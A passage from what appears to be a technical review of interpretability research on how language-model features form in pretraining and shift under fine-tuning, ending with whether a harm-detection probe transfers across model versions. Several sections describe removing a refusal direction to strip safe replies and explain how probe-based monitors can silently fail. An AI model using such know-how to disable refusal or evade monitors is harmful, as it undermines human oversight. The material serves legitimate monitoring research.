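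Ge and colleagues found examples of this in Pythia-160M. Three latents fired on long passages of repeated text, but each existed only during its own stretch of training. The researchers then searched dictionaries of different sizes for latents with a similar direction (a cosine of at least 0.7). They found three in a dictionary of 6,144 latents and eight in one of 98,304, with almost exactly one present at each checkpoint after step 2,000. So a larger dictionary splits a feature over time as well as by topic. Ge and colleagues describe such cases as rare and mostly limited to latents that fire often.

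Another option is to train a separate SAE at each checkpoint and then match latents by their firing. Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues (2026) did this in *Features have life history. And we should care*, accepting a match if the two latents' firing strengths had a correlation of at least 0.5. This method allows a feature's direction to change, but counts the feature as persistent only if its firing is stable. Differences between the SAEs can also prevent a match.

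The table shows what each method would typically report.

| What happens in the model | SAE-Track | Crosscoder | Matching by firing |
|---|---|---|---|
| A feature slowly rotates but fires on the same inputs | one latent with a moving direction | one latent with several directions | one persistent feature |
| A feature keeps its direction but fires on different inputs | one latent with a new description | one latent fades and another grows | one feature dies and another is born |
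| Nothing | one unchanged latent | one unchanged latent | usually a match, sometimes a false death and birth |

### The turning point near step 1,000

Ge and colleagues applied their crosscoders to a middle layer of Pythia-160M and Pythia-6.9B, at 32 checkpoints each. To test whether the length of a latent's decoder column measures how strongly the feature is present, they trained linear probes at each checkpoint to predict when the latent would fire. Probe error tended to be lower when the column was longer, with an average correlation of −0.87, so column length is a good guide to whether a feature is linearly decodable.

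Some features already exist in the randomly initialised network, and most of these detect particular tokens. They weaken suddenly around step 128, recover and then gradually fade. Most other features begin to form around step 1,000. Features that respond to the previous token appear at about steps 1,000–5,000, and those that depend on broader context mostly appear at steps 10,000–100,000.

Step 1,000 is also a turning point for directions. A typical feature's directions before and after it are nearly perpendicular. Directions rotate more slowly after that, and the final ones still have what Ge and colleagues call notable similarity to those just after the turning point. Similarity can be notable here without being large, because two random directions in Pythia-160M's 768 dimensions have a typical cosine of about 0.04. Even a cosine of 0.3, which means an angle of 73°, would stand out.

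The abrupt change at step 1,000 is probably not a rotation of existing features, because the measurement covers features that emerge during training. Before they emerge, their decoder columns are close to zero, so the columns' directions may be mostly noise. Noisy directions would be nearly perpendicular to the later ones even if no feature had rotated.

The model's behaviour also changes at this time. Ge and colleagues found that Pythia first learns mainly how common each token and each pair of neighbouring tokens is. *Crosscoding Through Time* (Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut, 2026) tested Pythia-1B on subject–verb agreement, which requires more than these frequencies. Accuracy rose from about chance after 128 million tokens (about step 64) to over 90% after 4 billion (about step 2,000). The turning point therefore looks more like the start of feature learning than like drift.

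Most features last once they have formed. Ge and colleagues report that most emergent features are present at more than 60% of the checkpoints. Only 21 of the 32 checkpoints (66%) are from step 1,000 or later, so a feature that forms at step 1,000 must survive almost to the end of training to exceed 60%. But a crosscoder latent can persist while its direction changes, so this result is evidence only that firing patterns last.

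### The output matrix changes at the same time

The output matrix is also learning. Let $w_v$ be its row for token $v$, so that a last activation $h$ gives the token a score of $h \cdot w_v$. If these become $h'$ and $w'_v$ at a later checkpoint, the score changes by

$$(h'-h)\cdot w_v + h'\cdot(w'_v-w_v).$$

The first term comes from the change in the activation and the second from the change in the matrix. A model might therefore start giving correct answers because its activations contain new information, or because its output matrix has changed to use information they already contained.

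He and colleagues separated the two by applying output matrices from other checkpoints to fixed activations. After "The keys to the cabinet", Pythia-1B at step 1,000 gives "is" a higher probability than "are". When they applied the output matrix from the end of training to the same activation, "are" became more likely than "is". Over a set of similar prompts, the swap raised accuracy from 80% to 92.5%. The gain depended on the final matrix's orientation. When they rotated it to match the step 1,000 matrix as closely as possible, accuracy fell to 56.6%. This suggests that the early activations already separated singular from plural along a direction that the final matrix reads.

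At step 512, a probe on Pythia-6.9B's last activations identified almost perfectly whether the subject was singular or plural, while the model's own choice of verb was still at chance. Output matrices from other intermediate checkpoints also did no better than chance on those activations. The property was decodable well before the model could express it, so studies that date a concept's appearance by the model's answers or by the logit lens can date it too late.

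He and colleagues also fitted a crosscoder to the output matrix, treating each token's row as an example and following it through 32 checkpoints. In all three Pythia models they studied, the matrix changed most between steps 512 and 1,600, a window that includes Ge and colleagues' turning point. Probes on the rows of Pythia-160M's matrix began to distinguish broad categories of words, such as nouns for animals, during roughly the same period. OLMo-2-7B, a model from a different developer, showed a similar peak in change 1–3% of the way through training, but the peak wasn't clearly larger than chance would produce.

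One possible explanation is that the weights move furthest when the learning rate is highest. In Pythia, the learning rate rises during a warm-up period at the start of training and peaks at step 1,430. He et al. tested this explanation for the output matrix by training four small models with 31 million parameters. Raising the matrix's learning rate fourfold made its features peak at step 32 instead of 64, and lowering it fourfold delayed the peak to step 128. Final losses were almost the same. Halving the length of the warm-up had no visible effect.

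The warm-up result is weaker evidence than it seems. If the learning rate rises linearly, halving the warm-up only doubles the rate at each early step. A fourfold increase moved the peak by just one checkpoint, so the shift from a twofold increase could easily be too small to detect. The experiment shows that the learning rate affects when the output matrix develops, but it doesn't explain the turning point in the middle layers.

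### Directions keep moving after features form

Xu and colleagues used SAE-Track to look at what happens to individual latents, mainly at layer 4 of Pythia-410M. They distinguished latents for a single token, such as "century", from latents for a concept, such as user authentication, which might fire on both "authentication" and "getRole()". By reading the strongest examples for 256 latents, they identified three patterns:

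- **Maintaining.** A latent for one token keeps responding to that token throughout training.
- **Shifting.** A latent changes from one token to another, or from a token to a concept.
- **Grouping.** A latent that fires on seemingly unrelated text gradually settles on one token or concept.

When a latent shifts, its feature may have changed, or a new feature may have taken over its index. These cases are hard to distinguish with SAE-Track.

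Their measure of how features form is less dependent on the SAEs. They took the 25 examples on which a latent fired most strongly at the end of training and looked at the model's activations for the same examples at earlier checkpoints. They then computed how similar these activations were to each other, compared with activations for random tokens:

$$M_i(t) = \overline{\mathrm{sim}}(\text{examples of feature } i) - \overline{\mathrm{sim}}(\text{random tokens}).$$

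$M_i$ depends on the angles between activations. Rotating all the activations at a checkpoint doesn't change those angles, so $M_i$ can show whether a feature has formed, whatever its direction. It was high from the start for single-token features, as one would expect when all the examples contain the same token. It started low for concepts and rose gradually. However, the examples came from the final SAE, so $M_i$ misses any concept that the model learned and later lost.

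Xu and colleagues called a feature "formed" once people could assign it a meaning that lasted until the end of training. The directions of many formed features kept rotating until late in training, so these features changed by the direction criterion while staying at least roughly the same by the firing criterion.

This could happen because each feature moves separately or because the whole residual stream rotates. McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, tested the second possibility in Pythia-70M by comparing steps 3,000 and 143,000. An SAE trained at one of these checkpoints failed completely at the other. Its explained variance was −0.86, which is worse than guessing the average activation every time. McCann then found the single rotation $R$ that best aligned the two checkpoints:

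$$R = \arg\min_{Q^\top Q = I} \sum_x \lVert Q\,h_{\text{new}}(x) - h_{\text{old}}(x) \rVert^2.$$

Here $h_{\text{old}}$ comes from the checkpoint on which the SAE was trained and $h_{\text{new}}$ from the other one. After this rotation, the frozen SAE explained 73% of the variance, compared with 91% for an SAE trained on the new checkpoint. All features therefore shared much of the change in direction, and one matrix could undo that shared part.

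McCann also transferred SAEs between Pythia-70M models trained from different random seeds. After a rotation, a transferred SAE's explained variance was within 2.5 percentage points of that of an SAE trained on the target model. Between the checkpoints at steps 3,000 and 143,000, a rotated SAE fell 18 points short. Fully trained models with different seeds seem to represent much the same things in different coordinates, whereas a model at step 3,000 hasn't yet learned everything it will represent by step 143,000. Explained variance depends mostly on the directions along which activations vary most, so a rare feature, such as one for a particular kind of harm, could move differently without changing the score much.

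Activations also change in length. In Pythia-160M, Stecher and colleagues found that the average activation at layer 5 shrank from a length of 40.4 at step 10,000 to 17.8 at the end of training. Uniform shrinking would leave a linear probe's AUC unchanged but make its alarm threshold wrong, unless someone rescaled the activations.

### Do firing patterns settle before directions?

Stecher and colleagues argue that features' firing patterns settle very early in training and their directions much later. They trained SAEs at four layers of Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M, at seven checkpoints from step 0 to step 143,000. They called a latent a "persistent carrier" if its firing pattern let them match it at four or more of the six checkpoints after step 0. Only 51 latents in the smaller model and 49 in the larger one met this criterion. The 51 are about 2% of the 2,408 latents active in the smaller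 model's SAEs at the end of training.

By step 1,000, 73% of the carriers in the smaller model and 59% in the larger one were already present. Their firing then correlated strongly with their final firing, but their directions had almost nothing in common with their final directions.

Part of this result comes from the selection rule. Suppose that firing settles early in half of 1,000 features and that direction, independently, also settles early in half, so neither tends to settle first. A researcher who keeps only features with stable firing will have 500 features whose firing settled early, but direction will have settled early in only 250 of them. She would conclude that firing settles first. If she had matched features by direction, she would have concluded the opposite.

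Selecting latents by their firing may not fully explain this result. A chain of matches with correlations of 0.5 can connect two latents that have little in common, so the selection doesn't guarantee the strong correlation between step 1,000 and the end of training. Xu and colleagues didn't select latents by their firing, and they also found that meaning settled before direction. But they judged meaning from a latent's strongest examples and direction from an exact cosine. Many small changes can alter the cosine while a short description of the latent stays the same, so this comparison is also biased towards finding that meaning settles first.

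If the whole residual stream rotates, as McCann's result suggests, every feature's direction changes while its firing pattern stays the same. The claim that directions move would then be true, but it would mostly describe a change in coordinates, not in individual features. Researchers could test this by fitting a rotation between checkpoints, applying it, and measuring how far each feature's direction still moves.

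Stecher and colleagues also tested how much the carriers matter by removing all of them at once and measuring the model's prediction loss in nats. (One more nat of loss means the model gives the correct token a probability about 2.7 times lower, on a geometric average.) In a separate test, they kept the carriers but replaced their final decoder directions with the ones from step 1,000.

| Change | Added loss, Pythia-160M | Added loss, Pythia-410M |
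|---|---|---|
| Remove the persistent carriers | 0.90 | 0.52 |
| Remove similarly broad latents that did not persist | 0.57 | 0.14 |
| Give the carriers their step 1,000 decoder directions | 0.96 | 0.61 |
| Give the carriers their step 1,000 encoders | 0.58 | 0.44 |

Using the old directions did as much damage as removing the carriers altogether. Stecher and colleagues conclude that the later adjustment of directions accounts for most of the carriers' importance. A simpler explanation is that writing along the wrong direction is worse than writing nothing. Take a latent that fires with strength $f$, and let $c$ be the cosine between its old and new directions. Removing it leaves a squared reconstruction error of $f^2$, while using the old direction leaves

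$$f^2 \lVert d_{\text{new}} - d_{\text{old}} \rVert^2 = 2f^2(1-c).$$

This error is larger than the removal error, $f^2$, whenever $c$ is below 0.5, and for perpendicular directions it is $2f^2$, twice as large. The transplant confirms that the old directions no longer work, but it would do so even if the whole stream had only rotated.

The estimates for Pythia-160M are also uncertain. The 95% interval for the effect of removing the carriers is 0.51 to 1.26 nats, which overlaps the interval for removing the latents that did not persist (0.27 to 0.90 nats). The intervals for Pythia-410M are much narrower and don't overlap, so the results for that model are better evidence that persistent latents matter more.

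The carriers that matter most to the model would be of little use to a monitor. In Pythia-160M, 19 of the 51 carriers had no clear interpretation or responded to things like broken characters and fragments of Chinese, Japanese or Korean text. Removing these 19 added 0.91 nats, though the interval was very wide. Removing the other 32, which included features for discourse and word endings, added 0.001 nats. The experiment therefore gives little reason to think that features that last through training and represent meaningful concepts are especially important to the model.

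It is also hard to know how many features persisted. Stecher and colleagues trained each SAE on at most about 256,000 activations, compared with 800 million tokens for Ge and colleagues' crosscoders. Latents that fired on the widest range of tokens at step 1,000 were about 70 times as likely to survive as the narrowest ones. Broad features may last longer, but SAEs trained with different seeds also tend to learn different rare latents, so a narrow latent may fail to match even if its feature persists. Measuring the share of narrow latents that match between two SAEs trained on the same checkpoint would help separate these explanations. Repeating the experiment with other seeds and a larger SAE training budget gave similar numbers of carriers, which supports the result for broad latents but doesn't show whether the unmatched narrow ones disappeared.

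Both models are tiny by current standards, as are those of Xu and McCann. Ge and colleagues' 6.9-billion-parameter model is the largest in which any of these studies tracked individual features' activations. But their crosscoder can't test whether firing settles first, because it assumes that a latent's firing stays the same.

### Changes that accuracy does not show

A feature can keep firing on the same inputs while its effect on the model's answers changes. Bayazit and colleagues looked for this by training crosscoders on groups of three checkpoints from Pythia, OLMo and BLOOM, all with about a billion parameters. For each latent $i$ and checkpoint $c$, they estimated the effect $e_i^c$ of removing the latent on the model's preference for the correct verb form. They then computed each checkpoint's share of the total effect:

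$$\mathrm{RelIE}_i^c = \frac{|e_i^c|}{|e_i^1| + |e_i^2| + |e_i^3|}.$$

The three Pythia checkpoints came after 1, 4 and 286 billion tokens. A latent for the word "man" had shares of 0.52, 0.01 and 0.46, so it affected verb agreement early and late but hardly in between. A latent for prepositions had shares of 0.00, 0.01 and 0.99. In general, latents for grammatical categories replaced latents for particular tokens, and this continued after 4 billion tokens, although accuracy on the task had stopped improving by then.

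Because the formula uses absolute values, it misses changes of sign. If removing a latent hurts the correct answer by 0.2 at one checkpoint and helps it by 0.2 at another, both checkpoints get the same share and the latent looks stable. The effects are also estimated from gradients rather than measured by removing each latent.

In the multilingual model BLOOM, the latents that mattered most for grammatical agreement in English, French, Spanish and Portuguese overlapped more after 341 billion tokens of training than after 55 billion, with similar accuracy at both points. Hindi and Arabic shared fewer of these latents. If a feature responds only to English at first and later to several languages, its firing pattern has changed, so a crosscoder may record it as one feature replacing another.

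Ge and colleagues saw a similar change of roles in Pythia-160M. In sentences such as "The teachers near the desk are", the model has to connect the verb to "teachers" rather than "desk". Two of the latents that contributed most detect the end of phrases like "near the desk", one more accurately than the other. These two and a third latent were each the most important at different points in training. A monitor that tracked only one of them would have missed the computation for part of the time, even though the model could do the task throughout.

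A whole layer can also reorganise late in training. Stecher and colleagues found that the SAE for the last layer of Pythia-160M had 612 active latents at step 80,000 but only 39 at step 120,000, and those 39 fired on every token. Training the SAE on ten times as much data made almost no difference. Measurements that don't use an SAE also changed. The largest activation values fell to about a seventh of their former size, and the activations' effective rank dropped from 84 to 28. The model's validation loss kept improving smoothly, so it did not reveal the change. The last measured layer of Pythia-410M showed no such collapse, so this may be a peculiarity of one small model.

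## Whether fine-tuning changes a representation or how it is read out

Developers turn a base model into an assistant through post-training, which usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate example replies. Later stages train the model to produce replies that people or other models rate more highly.

Post-training might change what the model's representations mean, so that a harm direction found in the base model stands for something else in the chat version. Or it might leave the representations in place and change how the model uses them to answer. The second hypothesis is close to the superficial alignment hypothesis, which *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) describes as the view that a model learns what it knows in pretraining and that post-training mainly teaches format and style. If the second hypothesis is right, tools built on the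 base model should still work on the chat version, even for questions the two models answer differently.

### Base-model dictionaries in chat models

Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *SAEs (usually) Transfer Between Base and Chat Models*, tested this early on. They trained one SAE on a middle layer of a base model and another on the same layer of its chat version. They then ran the chat model, replaced that layer's activations with the base SAE's reconstructions and measured the prediction loss. The usual score for this test is

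$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{L_{\text{deleted}} - L_{\text{SAE}}}{L_{\text{deleted}} - L_{\text{normal}}},$$

where $L_{\text{deleted}}$ is the loss when the activations are set to zero. On Mistral-7B, according to Tsatsos, the base SAE recovered 98.85% of the loss and the chat model's own SAE recovered 99.01%.

Deleting a whole layer's activations does so much damage that almost any reconstruction scores well by comparison. Deletion raised the loss from 1.70 to 10.37 nats, so a reconstruction that scores 98.85% still has a loss of about 1.80. But the losses with the two SAEs differ by less than 0.02 nats, and that comparison doesn't depend on whether deletion is a realistic baseline.

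There were two exceptions. First, neither SAE could reconstruct the other model's unusually large activations, which made up less than 1% of the total and occurred mostly at the start of a text or at line breaks. Kissane and colleagues left these out of the main test, and later fixed the problem by training the base SAE on another 5 million chat activations. Second, the base SAE failed on the chat version of Gemma v1 2B, whose weights had changed by an unusually large amount during fine-tuning.

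A follow-up, *Do Sparse Autoencoders (SAEs) transfer across base and finetuned language models?*, found the same contrast in more specialised models. Activations in a version of Mistral-7B trained on mathematics had an average cosine similarity of 0.96 to the base model's, and the base model's SAE worked reasonably well on them. For a version of Gemma trained on Python code, the similarity was 0.67 and its base model's SAE did much worse. The Gemma model had also been instruction-tuned first, so its activations had more opportunity to change.

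### The same features, firing on different text

In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) measured the effects of fine-tuning and of the type of text separately. They trained SAEs at three depths in six base models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. Switching from web text to chat text raised the share of variance the SAEs failed to explain by about 5%, and switching from the base model to the chat model added another 2–3%. Most of the 7–8% increase therefore came from the change in text rather than from fine-tuning.

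Galichin and colleagues then looked at the tokens, about 13–17% of the total, on which the two models' activations had a cosine similarity below 0.9. The base SAE still described the chat activations fairly well, but largely with different latents than it used for the base activations. Of the 100 latents the SAE keeps per token, the two models shared between 18 and 67, a Jaccard similarity of 0.1 to 0.5. They conclude that fine-tuning recombines existing features, a process they call feature drift.

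Low overlap between active latents can exaggerate a change, though. Suppose two latents point 10° apart and the SAE keeps only the stronger one. An activation between them, 4° from the first, fires the first. If it rotates 2° towards the second, it fires the second instead. The activations before and after the rotation have a cosine similarity of 0.999 but no active latents in common. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) correctly argues that any change in a frozen SAE's latents reflects a genuine change in the model, but that change may be much smaller than the change in the latents.

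*Tracking Universal Features Through Fine-Tuning and Model Merging* (2024) used a separate SAE for each version of a small Python model and found that most of the model's features disappeared after fine-tuning on Lua code or children's stories. It counted features as matching only if their correlation was above 0.8, so some of the losses probably come from differences between the SAEs rather than changes in the model.

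Galichin and colleagues' best evidence for feature drift comes from refusal in Gemma-2-2B. They picked the 64 base-SAE latents that responded most to harmful requests in the chat model and combined their decoder directions to approximate the refusal direction. Removing this combined direction from the chat model's activations cut the share of safe replies to harmful requests from 100% to about 10%, as removing the true refusal direction did. Adding it made the model refuse about half of harmless requests. They also picked 64 latents by their response in the base model, and only 5 were the same. Removing the direction built from these latents left about 70% of replies safe, and adding it caused almost no refusals.

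The base dictionary therefore contains directions that the chat model uses for refusal, but not the whole mechanism. The approximation had a cosine similarity of 0.51 to the true refusal direction, so it accounts for only about a quarter of that direction's squared length, and the rest could be new. The readings from the two models also came from different tokens, the end of the chat template in one and a line break in the other, which may explain some of the difference in firing.

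### When a crosscoder makes an old feature look new

In a crosscoder trained on a base model and its chat version, each latent has a decoder column for each model. If the two columns have similar lengths, researchers count the latent as shared. If the base model's column is close to zero, they count the latent as one that fine-tuning introduced. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) showed in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* that the sparsity penalty can make this classification wrong.

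The penalty multiplies a latent's firing strength by the combined length of its two columns. Suppose a feature contributes 1 unit to the chat activation and 0.15 units to the base activation. If the penalty has weight 0.4, the crosscoder chooses the base contribution $c$ that minimises

$$(0.15-c)^2 + 0.4c.$$

For $c \ge 0$ the minimum is at $c=0$, so the base column is zero. The same calculation gives a contribution of 0.8 in the chat model. The feature therefore appears to be absent from the base model, although it was present there weakly.

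The penalty also gives no advantage to a latent shared between the two models. When a shared latent with two columns of length 1 fires with strength 1, the penalty is $1\times(1+1)=2$. For a base-only latent and a chat-only latent with the same column length and firing strength, the total is also $1+1=2$. If the feature fires slightly differently in the two models, the separate latents reconstruct it better for the same penalty, and the crosscoder makes it look as if one feature disappeared and another appeared. Keeping a fixed number of latents per token, as a TopK SAE does, helps with both problems because it doesn't penalise column length, and a shared latent takes up one place where two separate latents would take up two.

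A crosscoder matches features by firing pattern, not by direction, so even a perfect one might classify Galichin and colleagues' refusal latents as new. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Robustness in Finetuned Reasoning Models* uses crosscoders and reports that fine-tuning for reasoning repurposes shared features and suppresses others found only in the base model. The "base-only" label needs the same check as the "chat-only" one, because the crosscoder's penalty applies equally to both models.

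According to Laubrock's summary of this research, much of what chat fine-tuning adds appears at chat-template tokens. A likely reason is that these tokens are rare or absent in pretraining, so fine-tuning can give them a new function without changing how the model represents ordinary words.

### Two judgments that post-training moved in opposite directions

Dictionaries show which features a model has available, but a model can represent the right answer and still give the wrong one. Laubrock therefore took six base models with 4 to 12 billion parameters, along with their post-trained versions, and compared each model's answers with the results of linear probes.

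In the first task, the models had to judge whether a German text was written by a human or by an AI. The 641 texts were chat messages, newspaper segments and textbook summaries, with human and AI versions of each. Laubrock scored each answer by the log probability of "AI" minus that of "human", and measured how well the scores separated the classes with

$$d' = \sqrt{2}\,\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{AUC}).$$

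$d'$ is the distance between the classes in standard deviations. The harm probe in the earlier example, with an AUC of 0.983, has a $d'$ of 3. A $d'$ of 0 is chance level, and a negative value means human texts tended to score as more AI-like than the AI texts.

Probes recovered the information easily, with a median $d'$ of 1.35 for the chat messages, 2.66 for the newspaper segments and 3.70 for the summaries. Simple classifiers based on word frequencies did at least as well, so the information was fairly shallow. The models' answers were mostly near chance and often below it, which gives a negative $d'$. A badly placed threshold can't explain this, because $d'$, like the AUC, depends only on the order of the scores.

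In the second task, the models judged negated statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China." The probes were almost perfect in every model, before and after post-training. The table shows how the answers changed. The highest possible $d'$ for this task was 4.54 because the number of statements was limited.

| Model | Authorship: average change in $d'$ | Negation: base model | Negation: post-trained model |
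|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | −0.61 | 0.06 | 3.46 |
| Gemma 3 12B | −0.44 | 1.97 | 4.54 |
| Qwen3 8B | −0.45 | 4.54 | 4.54 |
| OLMo 2 7B | −0.10 | 0.80 | 3.10 |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | −0.36 | −0.88 | 4.54 |
| OLMo 3 7B | −0.06 | 4.54 | 3.80 |

Post-training made the authorship judgments worse by an average of 0.34 and corrected the negation judgments in the four models that had got them wrong. In OLMo 2 and Apertus, whose developers released a checkpoint after every stage, the correction and most of the decline on authorship happened during supervised fine-tuning.

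The negation result is stronger than the authorship result. The authorship decline varied with the wording of the prompt, and it appeared with all three of Laubrock's wordings in only 8 of the 18 combinations of model and text type. In most conditions the models also gave the same answer to nearly every text, so $d'$ measures small differences in their confidence more than differences in the answers a user would see. The negation effects are much larger, although the two Gemma base models rarely answered "True" or "False", which makes their starting values less reliable.

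Laubrock also trained probes on affirmative statements and tested them on negated ones. In the base versions of OLMo 2 and Apertus, the probes tended to score false negated statements above true ones, with a $d'$ of −1.28 and −1.43. Their directions apparently encoded whether the city and the country belong together, regardless of the "not". After SFT, probes trained the same way tended to score true negated statements above false ones, with a $d'$ of 0.69 and 3.05. So SFT changed which statements scored high along the direction for affirmative truth, rather than only teaching the models to use a truth direction that they already had.

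### Finding where the change happens

If post-training changes only the readout, a probe trained on the base model should keep working on the tokens of the text and fail where the model forms its answer. Laubrock found roughly this pattern for authorship. On the text tokens, moving a probe between the base and final models lowered average $d'$ by at most 0.15 at any depth. At the last token of the prompt, the drop was between 0.7 and 1.9 in the upper third of the network.

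The first of these results is weaker than it looks, because many of the probes already had the maximum score, and the representations could have rotated somewhat without lowering it. The chat messages were hard enough to avoid this problem, and the largest average drop in score on them for any model was still only 0.16.

Probes can't show what causes the answers to change, so Laubrock used model stitching, joining the lower layers of one checkpoint to the upper layers of the other. This works without any translation between the layers because the two checkpoints share a parent, and the stitched models produced fluent text.

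In Apertus, the result depended more on the lower layers than the upper ones, which we wouldn't expect if post-training had altered only the last steps before the answer. On the textbook summaries, the base model had a $d'$ of 0.43 and the SFT model −0.04. A hybrid with the first 8 of its 32 layers from the base model and the rest from the SFT model scored 0.59. The opposite hybrid, with its first 8 layers from the SFT model and the other 24 from the base model, scored −0.50. Since that is worse than either original, stitching must have added some effect of its own. The experiment shows that the early weights can carry the difference between the models, but not that the difference arises there.

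Laubrock also used activation patching, a more precise method: he ran one checkpoint on a prompt, saved its activations at chosen tokens after one layer, and inserted them into the other checkpoint's run. At layer 16, patching the base model's activations for the text into the Apertus SFT model had almost no effect ($d'$ = −0.11). Patching in those for the question after the text raised $d'$ to 0.41, nearly the base model's level. OLMo 2 showed the same pattern.

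By layer 16, however, the question tokens have already read the text many times through attention. Replacing the text activations at that point comes too late to reveal an earlier change. Laubrock therefore repeated the experiment at 12 depths, and some early changes did appear:

- For authorship in Apertus, the text activations carried 22–46% of the difference between the checkpoints at layers 2 to 12 when patched from the SFT model into the base model. In OLMo 2 they carried none of it at any layer.
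- For negation in OLMo 2, pasting the SFT model's activations for the statement into the base model transferred 82% of the repair at layer 12. The base model's own upper layers then read them correctly.
- In the other three models, the same operation transferred at most 19–45% of the negation repair. But in Gemma 3 4B, pasting the base model's statement activations into the post-trained model at layer 11 removed nearly all of it.

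The OLMo 2 result is the clearest counterexample to the hypothesis that fine-tuning changes only how representations are read out. The result held when Laubrock put the statement before the question, so that the task could not affect how the model processed the statement. Supervised fine-tuning had changed how the model represents a negated sentence, and the readout from before fine-tuning was good enough.

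These experiments also show that the two hypotheses are hard to separate. If we are asking how the model represents the text, the activations on the question tokens are part of the readout. But they are also representations, and a probe trained on them may become less accurate when fine-tuning changes them. Whether fine-tuning preserved the representation therefore depends on which token's activations we examine.

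### A small training set can reverse the readout

Laubrock searched the SFT data of OLMo 2 and found 2,685 requests to judge whether statements were true or false, but none to judge whether a text was written by an AI. This may explain why post-training repaired the first judgment and damaged the second, and it fits the idea that training improves a readout when it includes suitable examples. But a search for particular phrases can miss examples, and the data contain many other tasks that might teach a model to handle negation.

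A training experiment gives better evidence. Laubrock fine-tuned the OLMo 2 base model on 20,000 ordinary conversations and 1,994 authorship judgments about German news. With correct labels, $d'$ reached 2.18 on the newspaper segments and 1.39 on the textbook summaries, compared with −0.06 and 0.03 with random labels. On the chat messages, the $d'$ of the model trained on correct labels fell to −0.58, but a probe could still decode authorship from them about as well as before ($d'$ of 1.32, compared with 1.42).

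The model had learned to follow cues that identify AI-written news. To check this, Laubrock trained a probe on news in the original base model and applied it to the chats, where it tended to give the wrong answer. The fine-tuned model's answers to individual chats correlated at 0.68 with that probe's scores, compared with 0.04 after training on random labels. So the fine-tuned model was using a representation that the base model already had.

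None of this explains the original decline on authorship. Fine-tuning on the ordinary conversations alone didn't reproduce it, perhaps because Laubrock used only about 2% of the official data and a lighter form of training.

### Refusal depends on how the model learned it

Different post-training methods may leave different mechanisms in a model. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B to refuse harmful requests in three ways: plain SFT, SFT on replies that first reason about whether the request is harmful, and ORPO, which learns from pairs of better and worse replies.

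In all three models, each method moved the refusal direction away from the base model's and from those the other methods produced. The directions from plain SFT and ORPO were closer to each other than either was to the direction from training with reasoning. In Llama and Qwen, the gap between harmful and harmless prompts peaked at around layers 22 to 30 after plain SFT or ORPO, but grew gradually through the network after training with reasoning.

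The components responsible for refusal also differed. In Llama, patching had the strongest effect at a single attention head after plain SFT and at the layer 31 MLP after training with reasoning. After ORPO, the effect was spread over several MLPs. Two models fine-tuned from the same model can therefore use different components to refuse the same request.

The training method may not be the only cause of the difference in direction. ORPO needs paired replies, so it used a different set of prompts. The models also refused at different rates. On one test of harmful requests, attacks succeeded against Llama 34% of the time after plain SFT, 7% after training with reasoning and 1% after ORPO. Some of the difference in direction could therefore reflect how thoroughly each model had learned to refuse. Training each model twice with the same method would show how much the directions vary by chance.

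### Features that fade or collide

Fine-tuning can also make a model worse at things it used to do. Researchers in continual learning, who train networks on one task after another, call this catastrophic forgetting. Masip, van de Ven and colleagues (2026), in *Putting a Face to Forgetting*, distinguish two causes. A feature's vector can change so that later layers no longer read it properly, or the feature can lose what they call allocated capacity:

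$$C_i = \frac{(\phi_i\cdot\phi_i)^2}{\sum_j(\phi_i\cdot\phi_j)^2}.$$

Here $\phi_i$ is a vector whose length shows how strongly the layer encodes the feature. If it is perpendicular to every other feature, its capacity $C_i$ is 1. If training rotates it until it is 60° from one other feature, and both have length 1, its capacity falls to $1/(1+0.25)=0.8$. If the feature then fades to half its length, its capacity falls to 0.5. A feature that fades without overlapping any other keeps a capacity of 1.

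Masip and colleagues say that retraining a misaligned readout can fix it, but that later layers can't recover lost capacity. The second claim is too strong for the two-feature example. In two dimensions, a readout at right angles to the second feature can still recover the first exactly, though it will amplify any noise. Overlap does cause a real loss for linear readouts under superposition, because a readout then can't recover one feature without picking up some of the others.

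In their simplified model, a feature that the new task never activates receives no gradient, so it stays the same unless weight decay, a common technique that shrinks weights during training, makes it fade. Updates disrupt a feature most when both tasks use it but need it to affect the output in opposite directions. Applying this directly to a language model would be risky because the simplified model assumes that training can adjust each feature's vector independently.

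Forgetting in language models is sometimes only a loss of access. Dimakopoulos, Cohen and Konstas (2026), in *MoRFI*, fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B on questions and answers, varying the share of facts that the base model didn't know. The more unknown facts they included, the worse the models became at answering other questions. They then steered the models trained only on unknown facts along single SAE latents, which restored some of the correct answers. A model fine-tuned on familiar facts could also give 72–87% of the restored answers. Those facts must have survived in the weights. The facts that steering didn't recover may be gone, or recovering them may require steering along more than one latent.

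### Direction, firing, readout or loss?

Fine-tuning often rotates the directions that represent concepts, but the rotation doesn't seem to be specific to particular concepts. Tsatsos compared the rotation of the harm direction with that of 38 directions built from unrelated labels, such as whether a prompt starts with "How". When fine-tuning used reasoning examples written by a stronger model, all of them rotated by comparable amounts. The amount of change also depends on the kind of training. In a preliminary run, models trained only by reinforcement learning had activations almost identical to the base model's, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.9998.

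The best example of a change in firing is refusal in Gemma-2-2B, and the truth direction in Apertus is another. The news-label training experiment best shows a change in readout, because the probes on the text barely changed while the answers reversed. The repair of negation in OLMo 2 was partly a different kind of change, because the representation of the sentence itself changed.

Loss of information is the hardest change to establish. In four of Laubrock's six model families, probes trained from scratch on the final model decoded authorship at the last token less well than probes trained on the base model. The largest drop in $d'$ was 0.90, for Gemma 3 4B on the textbook summaries. Authorship was still easy to decode from the text tokens, so the model had lost the information only at the last token, where it forms the answer. A nonlinear probe might still find it there.

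## What a monitor trained on one layer and one model version can rely on

The engineer trained her harm probe on layer 17 of one version of Llama-3.1-8B. Her argument for using it elsewhere without retraining has four premises:

1. The information is still present, so some linear classifier could still tell harmful requests from harmless ones.
2. The probe's direction still separates the two classes.
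3. The threshold still fits, so the probe catches enough harmful requests without too many false alarms.
4. The label still describes what the probe reads. High scores indicate harm rather than, say, alarming words or a coming refusal.

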